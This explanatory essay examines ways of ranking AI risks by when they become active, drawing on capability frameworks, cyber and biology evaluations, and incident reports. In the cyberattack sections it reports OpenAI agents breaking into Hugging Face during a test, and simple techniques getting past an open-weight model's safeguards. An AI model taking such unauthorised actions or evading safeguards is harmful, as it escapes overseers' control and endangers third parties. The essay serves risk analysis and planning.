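# Prioritising AI Safety Work by When Risks Become Active: Strengths and Limits

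## What it means to prioritise AI risks by when they become active

Prioritising AI safety work by when risks become active is a way of deciding what to fund and what to work on first. A planner, such as a foundation or the head of a research team, estimates when each risk from artificial intelligence will be able to do serious harm. They then sort the risks into those already doing harm, those likely to do so within a few years and those further off, and use these groups to set the order of work.

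AI risks have to be put in some order because money and skilled people are scarce. A researcher who spends a year on detecting AI-written fraud can't spend that year on controlling machines far more able than any human. Fraudsters already use AI, while nobody has built such machines yet. An organisation that works only on present harms may have nothing ready for later ones, but ignoring present harms leaves their victims without help.

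Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently made a decision of this kind. Its interpretability team studies what goes on inside neural networks, and its main aim used to be a full account of their mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less about them by reading what they write. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and researchers need to find out why. Besides timing, the team considered how difficult the full account had proved to get. Planners need separate terms for how soon research will be useful, which is what the 6 to 18 months measure,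 and how soon a danger will arrive.

### The basic terms

A steep staircase is no danger to a baby who cannot move about. It becomes dangerous once the baby can crawl and the door to the landing is open. That moment is the *activation* of the risk, the point at which it can cause serious harm in practice because the conditions stated for it now hold. The harm itself may come later or not at all, since the baby may crawl for months and never fall.

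The parents do not know what day their baby will start crawling. They expect it between seven and ten months, and that span is the *activation window*. For AI risks, the window is usually years long.

Their countermeasure is a stair gate. Suppose it takes six weeks to be delivered and fitted. This is its *lead time*, the time between starting work on a countermeasure and having it working. The *intervention window* is the period in which people can still put a countermeasure in place, or in which it still works well. For the gate, this window opens long before the baby crawls and stays open after crawling starts, because a late gate still protects the child once it is fitted. But parents who want protection from the earliest likely day of crawling have to order the gate when the baby is about five and a half months old and shows no sign of crawling.

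A risk has an activation window, and each countermeasure has its own intervention window, so one risk can have several intervention windows. For example, the parents can fit a stair gate early, but they can't teach the child to come down the stairs backwards until later. This also means that work on a distant risk may need to start early if the countermeasure takes a long time to build.

### The Longterm Wiki model

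The most explicit version of the method is the *AI Risk Activation Timeline Model*, a page in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. The page, last edited on 26 December 2025, is meant to map when different AI risks become critical, so that planners can decide where to put resources and when to step in. Its premise is that risks activate at different times, as AI systems gain abilities, people deploy them in new settings and barriers to misuse fall. It covers 33 risks in three groups.

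| Group | Headline dates | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already active | 2020–2024 | Disinformation at scale; phishing emails aimed at a particular person; fraud against the elderly with cloned voices | Intervene immediately |
| Near-term | 2025–2027 | Help with making biological weapons; AI that finds unknown software flaws by itself | Prepare defences before the threshold |
| Long-term | 2030–2050 and beyond | Superintelligent AI with goals its makers did not intend; AI that improves its own design | Do basic research now |

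The thresholds in the table are *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a risk changes in kind under the model. Thirteen of the 33 risks are in the active group. Some of these are faults in the systems rather than misuse by people, such as chatbots' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

The dates in the group headings skip 2028 and 2029, and many individual risks have windows that extend beyond their group's dates. The near-term group includes a mass unemployment crisis, with a window of 2026 to 2030, and the loss of human expertise through reliance on AI, with a window of 2026 to 2032. In the long-term group, the window for strategic deception, in which AI systems hide their intentions from the people training them, opens in 2027, three years before the heading's start date.

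The model also gives each of six countermeasures a year when its intervention window opens and a year when it closes. Screening against biological weapons runs from 2020 to 2027, with a note that the world missed the opening. Defensive AI for computer security runs from 2023 to 2026. The window for the foundations of alignment, the research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, opened earliest, in 2015, and stays open until 2035 or later. So the work with the longest window is aimed largely at the most distant risks, and it has to start before those risks become active.

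The recommended spending, by contrast, favours the most urgent work. Under the model, $3–5 billion a year would go to critical work between now and 2027, $1–2 billion to work between 2025 and 2030 that lays a foundation for dealing with later risks, and $500 million to $1 billion to long-term preparation. At the midpoints of these ranges, nearly two thirds of the money goes to the most urgent tier and about an eighth to the most distant.

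How far anyone should rely on these figures depends on their source, a wiki published by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small organisation that makes software for estimation and forecasting. The page is a reference article that makes recommendations but reports no experiment or survey of its own. It seems unlikely to be revised. QURI started in 2019 and announced about seven years later, in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, that it would keep its key software running but do no new research.

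Some of the rows on active risks name a source, such as Reuters for election disinformation and IBM Security for phishing. The figures for future risks have much less support. The entry for bioweapons uplift, meaning how much more AI helps a person make such a weapon than other resources do, puts progress at "60-80% to threshold". A reader cannot tell what 0% would be, what the unit is or how anyone would measure a rise from 60 to 70. Longterm Wiki lists the kinds of evidence it draws on, including technical benchmarks and expert surveys, but doesn't show how it gets from that evidence to these percentages or to those in its table of probabilities by year. The page's record has an empty field for sources, and its to-do list still includes a "Quantitative Analysis" section with eight placeholders.

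The budget figures are inconsistent too. Interpretability research requires $500 million to $1 billion a year in one table but receives $300–600 million in another. The foundations of alignment cost $2–5 billion a year, at least twice the whole budget of the long-term tier. The page does not show how the figures were calculated, so a reader cannot tell which ones the wiki's editors would stand by. The page is still useful as a description of the method, because it gives specific answers at every stage where a planner would need them, but its dates and budgets are proposals rather than evidence about AI.

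### Sorting by time before the wiki

Long before 2025, researchers were sorting the effects of AI by how far in the future they were. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a panel on long-term AI futures. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, asked the panel to consider what people in the field could do early on to improve the long-term results for society. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018), the response led Horvitz to design the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a new panel reassesses the field about every five years for at least a century. By 2020 the split between near-term and long-term research was common enough that *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl, 2020) warned against giving it too much prominence.

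*Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), written by the founder of AI100 and three of its leaders, describes a growing divide between people who focus on the short-term implications of AI and people who focus on the long-term ones, and holds that both kinds of implication are critically important. Several of its ten recommendations concern harms already visible in 2024, such as the use of AI for disinformation and impersonation. Another deals with what it calls deep currents, slow influences on people's sense of themselves and their dependence on AI companions, which may not be apparent or measurable at first. The last concerns catastrophes, including AI-designed proteins that could help someone create a fast-spreading pathogen, and the irrecoverable loss of human control over AI systems. To guard against these, the paper recommends simulations, deliberate attempts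 to make safeguards fail, and laws that keep powerful systems out of use until they meet standards of due diligence.

Horvitz and colleagues do not rank the ten items on their list or attach dates, probabilities or budgets to them. They call for vigorous work on "the *now* and the *soon*" as the way to deal with both short-term and long-term issues, and they cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there to do. Few people would object to the list, but it is of limited help to somebody who can fund only three of the ten items. The wiki's model is meant to help with that choice.

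Unlike the wiki page, AI100 has a fixed schedule for review. By its own account, a panel returns to the same standing questions every five years. Earlier panels reported in 2016 and 2021, and Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, presented the newest report in November 2026. Any sorting by time becomes outdated, so a fixed cycle is a sensible precaution. Five years is a long interval, though, because a three-year window like the wiki's near-term one can begin and end between two reports.

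### What planners get from it

The method's first attraction is that it makes urgency explicit. Without dates, people can call a risk urgent when they mean that it is serious or has been in the news. If a planner writes that the window for defensive cyber AI closes in 2026, others can dispute the claim at the time and check it afterwards.

The method also identifies urgent work. In the wiki's model, a delay reduces the effectiveness of work on international governance by 80%, but of research on AI control by only 20%. AI control research develops ways to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are wrong. If a funder thinks the two equally valuable and can start only one this year, ranking them by importance alone doesn't settle which to choose. On the model's figures, the funder should begin with governance and leave control research until next year.

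A planner who gives each group of risks its own share of the money prevents one group from crowding out the others. Present risks such as fraud and disinformation could absorb any budget because they produce victims and headlines every week. A distant risk such as superintelligence could do the same because the possible loss is so large that everything else looks small beside it. The stated hope in the wiki's model is to build capacity for long-term problems "before crisis mode sets in".

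In practice the method comes down to four steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

1. Define. The planner states the conditions under which a risk counts as active. For the parents these were a crawling baby and an open door.
2. Date. The planner gathers evidence on when those conditions will hold and settles on a window, as the parents did with seven to ten months.
3. Weigh. The planner turns the window into a priority by comparing what more money or effort would achieve on this risk and on others. The parents have a gate to buy, but perhaps also a smoke alarm that does not work.
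4. Schedule. The planner counts back from the window by the lead time to find the day on which work has to start.

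## Deciding when a risk counts as active

Activation is harder to define for AI risks than it was for the parents with the staircase, because a planner has to choose which conditions matter and how strictly to read them. The wiki's model has four criteria: AI systems have the necessary ability, people have deployed them in settings where that ability matters, the barriers that used to prevent misuse have eroded, and somebody has a motive to exploit the situation. Cyberattack is a good test case because most of the relevant events can be dated.

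### The four criteria applied to cyberattack

AI models' ability to attack computers grew in stages. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the second-highest level on its scale, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner does not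 allow. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level. Even a planner who considers only ability therefore has three possible dates within eight months for when the risk became active, depending on how much ability they require.

An ability can exist for months while the public has no access to it. Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

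A risk can also become active without a public release, while a developer is testing its own AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

GLM-5.3 lowered the barriers to misuse. It is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 was also close to Mythos Preview in ability, with 50 working exploits in 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in this comparison, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3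 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Criminals and spies had a motive to break into computers long before AI could help them, so the motive criterion hardly affects the date when the risk of cyberattack counts as active. It matters more for biological weapons, since few groups want to start an epidemic that could kill their own members. A motive also doesn't guarantee an attack. Blanco reports that, according to the AI writer Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. That is weak evidence of safety, because a month is short and attackers seldom announce which tools they use.

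### Whether a risk needs all four

Planners have to decide how to combine the criteria before they can say when a risk becomes active. For cyberattack, the date changes a good deal depending on how they combine them.

| What the planner requires | When AI-enabled cyberattack became active |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four criteria | Before modern AI, since criminals already had the motive |
| Ability at OpenAI's High level | February 2026 |
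| Ability to build sophisticated exploits unaided | April 2026 |
| Ability at OpenAI's Critical level | September 2026 |
| All four, with ability close to that of Mythos Preview | By early September 2026 |
| A serious attack publicly traced to GLM-5.3 | Not by 6 October 2026 |

For misuse, requiring all four criteria is much more sensible than accepting any one, since an attacker needs a capable system, access to it, a way around its safeguards and a reason to attack. One criterion can't be enough, because every crime with a motive would then count as an active AI risk, whether or not AI could help anyone commit it.

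The break-in at Hugging Face fits the list less well, because no criminal was involved. OpenAI now plans for two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking actions that nobody authorised. Only the first requires a human motive. Each route should probably have its own list of conditions, all of which must hold before the risk counts as active. For unauthorised actions, the conditions might be enough ability, a connection to real systems and containment too weak to hold the agents. All three held in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 made comparable ability available to any criminal who wanted it.

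A planner who requires all four criteria counts a risk as active from the date the last one is met, while a planner who accepts any one counts it from the date the first is met. Suppose each criterion has an 80% chance of holding by a certain year, and the four are independent. The chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 99.8%. In practice the criteria are linked. For example, releasing an open-weight model deploys an ability and removes barriers at the same moment, and links like this push the 41% up towards 80%. Even so, two planners who agree on all the evidence can publish very different probabilities if they combine the criteria differently.

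### Probabilities by year

Nobody knows an activation date in advance, so the formal version of the method treats it as an uncertain quantity, *T*. The cumulative probability *F(t)* is the chance that *T* falls in year *t* or earlier. *F(t)* never falls as *t* increases, and it need not reach 100%, because some risks may never become active.

The wiki's model has a table of such probabilities. For cyber operations it gives 40% by 2025 and 75% by 2027, and for biological weapons uplift 25% and 50%. A planner at the end of 2025 who believes that neither risk is active yet needs a different number, the chance that activation comes in the next two years given that it has not come already. Writing *t1* for 2025 and *t2* for 2027, and taking "by 2025" to mean by the end of that year, the derivation goes like this:

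1. The chance that activation comes after *t1* but no later than *t2* is *F(t2) − F(t1)*.
2. The chance that it has not come by *t1* is *1 − F(t1)*.
3. To condition on an event, one divides by its probability. The chance of activation between the two years, given none before, is therefore *(F(t2) − F(t1)) / (1 − F(t1))*.

For cyber operations this is (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.35 / 0.60, or about 58%. For biological weapons it is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.25 / 0.75, or about 33%.

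In 40 of a hundred possible worlds, the cyber risk is active by the end of 2025. The planner has learned that the real world is one of the other 60, and in 35 of those the risk becomes active by the end of 2027. A planner who subtracted one column of the table from the other would get 35% and 25%, underestimating both risks.

If a risk that is not yet active has the same chance of becoming active in 2026 as in 2027, the same figures give a yearly chance of about 35% for cyber operations and 18% for biological weapons. If neither risk were active by the end of 2026, a planner would use these as the chances for 2027.

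All of this depends on the planner being able to tell whether a risk has become active. The table gives a 40% chance of activation "by 2025", but the wiki's editors last changed the page with five days left in 2025, so the figure was almost entirely about the past. With a sharp definition of "active" and good evidence, it should have been close to 0% or 100%. Perhaps nobody had updated an old forecast, or the editors were unsure whether secret systems had the ability. The figure may also reflect doubt about what "active" meant. In that case the formula can't help, because it requires the planner to know that activation has not happened.

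### Where the model is inconsistent

The dates given for biological weapons are inconsistent. Help with making them is listed in the near-term group, headed 2025–2027, but the probability table gives only a 50% chance that this risk becomes active by 2027. The window for screening against biological weapons also closes in 2027, so if the table is right, there is an even chance that screening stops being useful before the risk becomes active.

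Another page of the same wiki, the *AI-Bioweapons Timeline Model*, treats the risk as a progression through several thresholds, "not a binary state", with very different arrival times for different threats. That is more plausible than a single date, since helping a novice follow a known recipe is much easier than designing a new pathogen. But it makes it unclear which threshold the single row in the probability table refers to. The 50% could be the chance that AI gives serious help to novices by 2027, or the chance that it helps with something new by then.

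The word "active" also has two meanings in the model. Fraud with cloned voices is classed as active, and it already has victims. For near-term risks such as biological weapons, the advice is to prepare defences before the threshold, so "active" there means that AI has reached a certain ability, whether or not anyone has used it. The date when a risk becomes active can differ by years depending on which meaning is used. If ability is enough, voice fraud became active when cloned voices became convincing, before anyone lost money. Biological weapons uplift, however, would become active only when somebody carried out an attack with AI's help if harm were necessary, and a 50% chance of that by 2027 would be far more alarming than a 50% chance that AI could give such help. The definition used here, that a risk is active once it can cause serious harm in practice, falls between the two because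 it requires more than an ability in a laboratory but does not require a victim.

Then there is the statement that bioweapons uplift is "60-80% to threshold". Without a measured scale, it could mean at least four things.

- It could be a test score. If so, the threshold needs a score too, and the pace of improvement matters more than the distance left. OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on the capture-the-flag exercise in three months. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early January 2026, eight months before OpenAI declared a model Critical. A full score on that exercise was never the definition of Critical, so the line could not have predicted the date.
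- It could be the share of necessary steps that AI can help with. But a person who can do four of the five steps in making a weapon has no weapon, and the fifth may be much harder than the rest put together.
- It could be the share of the waiting time that has passed. Then a reader would need to know when the wait began.
- It could be a probability. This reading conflicts with the model's own table, which has 25% by 2025 and 50% by 2027.

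Even companies that can test their own models as much as they like have found it hard to say how far those models are from a dangerous threshold. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in testing, meant to keep current models a safe distance from such a threshold. Anthropic removed that requirement in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

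### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

The most careful public definitions of capability thresholds come from AI developers. Several have published safety frameworks, documents in which a company describes dangerous levels of ability and what it will do when its models reach them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it.

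For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. This definition is much more precise than a percentage, though people still have to judge what "many" means and which targets are well protected.

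Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers "capability or usage" thresholds of four kinds:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- AI that can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this sort.
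- AI that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage which greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- AI that can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

Biological weapons therefore have two thresholds but only one row in the wiki's probability table. The sabotage threshold depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do, so it already includes part of the wiki's deployment criterion. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattack, even though Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities. A planner who counted a risk as active once a developer declared its threshold crossed would date cyberattack to September 2026 under OpenAI's framework and have no date for it under Anthropic's.

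These definitions also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy matched levels of ability with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. In the present version, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of a fixed list of controls. It also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed.

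The threshold for automated research illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic counts it as met if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to bring greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied capability by 9 on some measure, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

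*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote in a financial filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met it. Both conclusions can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. But a planner looking for an activation date can't treat them as equivalent, since the safety document's conclusion is about an existing model and the filing's depends on future ones.

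### From a crossed threshold to a risk in the world

A threshold in these frameworks describes what a system can do, usually in tests that bring out its full ability. Crossing one does not mean that serious harm is now likely, because harm also depends on who can use the system, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves. OpenAI, for example, declared Astra Critical and in the same announcement judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

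An outside review reached a similar result for automated research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to confidential data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, but they agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models at that date was low. A planner who recorded the risk as active in July based on the threshold alone would have gone beyond what the reviewers believed.

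Harm can also occur before a developer declares that a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. Astra, the first model it later designated, was not involved. A developer's declaration is therefore useful evidence that the ability criterion holds, but it can't define when a risk becomes active.

### Harms that grow by degrees

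A more basic objection to this approach is that most harms have no starting date. Losses to fraud grow a little each month, and people's reliance on AI deepens slowly. In March 2025, Anthropic stopped planning its thresholds one complete safety level at a time, partly because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

A cut-off on something that changes gradually can turn tiny differences into large ones. Zinner reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's confidential report imply that progress accelerated 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it. The world is unlikely to be much safer at 1.97 than at 2.00, and probably nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to two decimal places. In February, Anthropic (2026) had admitted that ruling out an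 earlier version of this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would have liked.

The reply is that decisions need cut-offs even if harms develop gradually. A company either releases a model this month or holds it back, and a foundation either funds a project or does not.

This seems right, but it doesn't fully support the wiki's model. It shows that a planner must choose a cut-off, not that the risk itself has one. If the cut-off depends on the decision, different decisions about the same risk can have different cut-offs. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security and paused some internal work on 7 August, as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for the firmer conclusion it announced on 1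 September. A mistaken pause in some internal work does much less harm than a mistaken release, so it made sense to act on weaker evidence.

The choice of cut-off matters more when the harm grows slowly. Suppose a planner calls a risk active once it does a certain amount of damage a year, and a colleague sets the bar four times higher. The colleague's date is two years later if the damage doubles every year, but more than 14 years later if it grows by 10% a year. The choice therefore matters little for cyberattack, where ability has risen so fast that most reasonable definitions give dates within the same year. It matters much more for slow harms such as the loss of human expertise through reliance on AI. The wiki's window for that risk is 2026 to 2032, and a small change in what counts as a serious loss could move the window by more than its own length.

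## Capability tests, trials and incidents as evidence for a window

Once a planner has decided what "active" means for a risk, they need evidence of when its conditions will hold. The parents with the staircase can get such evidence by watching how the baby moves on a rug, looking up the age at which most babies crawl, or waiting until the baby falls and bumps its head. The fall would be conclusive, but a gate ordered afterwards would come too late to prevent it.

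Planners who date AI risks face the same trade-off between certainty and warning.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and simulated attacks | What a system is able to do | Whether people can get hold of the ability, and whether it works on real targets |
| Randomised trials | Uplift, or how much better people do with AI than without it | Whether newer systems or more skilled people would do better |
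| Incident reports | Harm that has happened | Harm that nobody noticed, and harm still to come |
| Trend lines | When systems may reach the next level of a measured ability | Whether the trend will last, and what danger the next level brings |

A simulated attack tests only ability, one of the wiki's four criteria. A real attack by criminals is evidence that all four (ability, access, weak barriers and a motive) were met together at least once. In research on cyberattack, biological weapons and persuasion, studies seem to conflict, mostly because they measured different things.

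### Cyberattack: a hard test and ordinary incidents

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

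The network, Zero Energy, imitates a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with a machine on the network but no network login details. Each model had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research department's computers. The designers had planted a weak route in AISI's earlier networks but not in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own way in. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

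GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. AISI had spent five months building the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so 78% is a reasonable lower limit for this network under these conditions. Its success rate on other networks is much less certain, because several of the conditions were unusual.

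- AISI switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with hacking. They make a large difference in public use: OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected servers directly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likens this to starting with a foothold that an attacker would normally have to win first.
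- The software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network was small and had no cloud services, so it offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could also improve these results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

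Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", or the head start in AISI's network may have mattered. On Irregular's tasks that involve evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. So there is good evidence of a jump in the ability to break in, but very little of a jump in the ability to go unnoticed, which can't be tested on a network without a security team.

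The real attacks reported over the same months were much more ordinary. These reports come mostly from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws found, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported. Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

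The rise therefore seems to have begun up to 12 weeks before the public heard of it. The statements may not refer to quite the same thing, since one concerns the exploitation of software flaws and the other AI-assisted attacks in general. Still, victims take time to notice attacks and agencies take time to collect reports, so a planner who waits for incident figures will usually date the start of a risk too late.

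*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no novel weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked before. They had combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The low price probably explains much of this use. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one long AISI test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

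Zero Energy and the incident reports are therefore evidence about different risks. One is that attackers carry out familiar attacks faster and more cheaply, and this risk has been active since about September 2026. The other is that anyone who wants to can carry out original attacks on well-protected networks. Some models can carry out such attacks, at least where no security team is watching, but OpenAI still controls access to those models.

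A planner can estimate a rough window for the second risk from how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models. In 2025, AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind in cyber ability, and The Decoder reports a newer estimate of about four months. Counting from 1 September 2026, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical, a lag of four to ten months gives a window of January to July 2027. The later end is uncertain because AISI warned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Once open models do catch up, the condition that makes Zero Energy least like public use of Astra would be realistic, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they run on their own computer.

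### Biological weapons: a trial that found little and a company that took precautions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had their safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

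The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

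Novices do much better with AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Laboratory work also requires steady hands and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which may be easier to learn from a video than from text. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong.

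In September 2026, however, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds, which covers significant help to people with basic technical training, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. This appears to conflict with the trial's findings on whether AI gives novices serious help.

They can both be right, mainly because the models were different. The trial ended in August 2025, more than a year before Opus 5.5 came out. The people may also differ. Only half of the volunteers had a background in the biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, so someone with basic technical training could well get more out of the same model.

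The standard of proof also differs. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed an effect, while a company choosing safeguards may ask whether it can rule one out. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 for that reason in May 2025, and said at the time that it had not established whether the model was past the threshold. Opus 4 was among the models the volunteers used. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, so its result does not show that this precaution was a mistake.

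Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did, so they calculate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. A planner might have thought beforehand that a tripling and no effect were equally likely.

1. If AI really tripled the odds, a trial like this would miss it 27% of the time.
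2. If AI had no effect, the trial would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time.
3. After a result of "no significant difference", the chance of a tripling is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95), or about 22%.

For a doubling, the same calculation gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. The trial should make the planner doubt that mid-2025 models greatly helped complete beginners, but it barely changes the case for a moderate effect.

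Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A planner could reasonably conclude from them that the risk from untrained people had probably not become active by the end of 2025. In that case, the wiki's table implies about a 33% chance that it becomes active by the end of 2027, as calculated earlier. Anthropic's decision about Opus 5.5 is a reason to raise that estimate, though a trial of Opus 5.5 would be better evidence than either the decision or Hong and colleagues' results.

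### Persuasion: large effects in the open, small ones in secret

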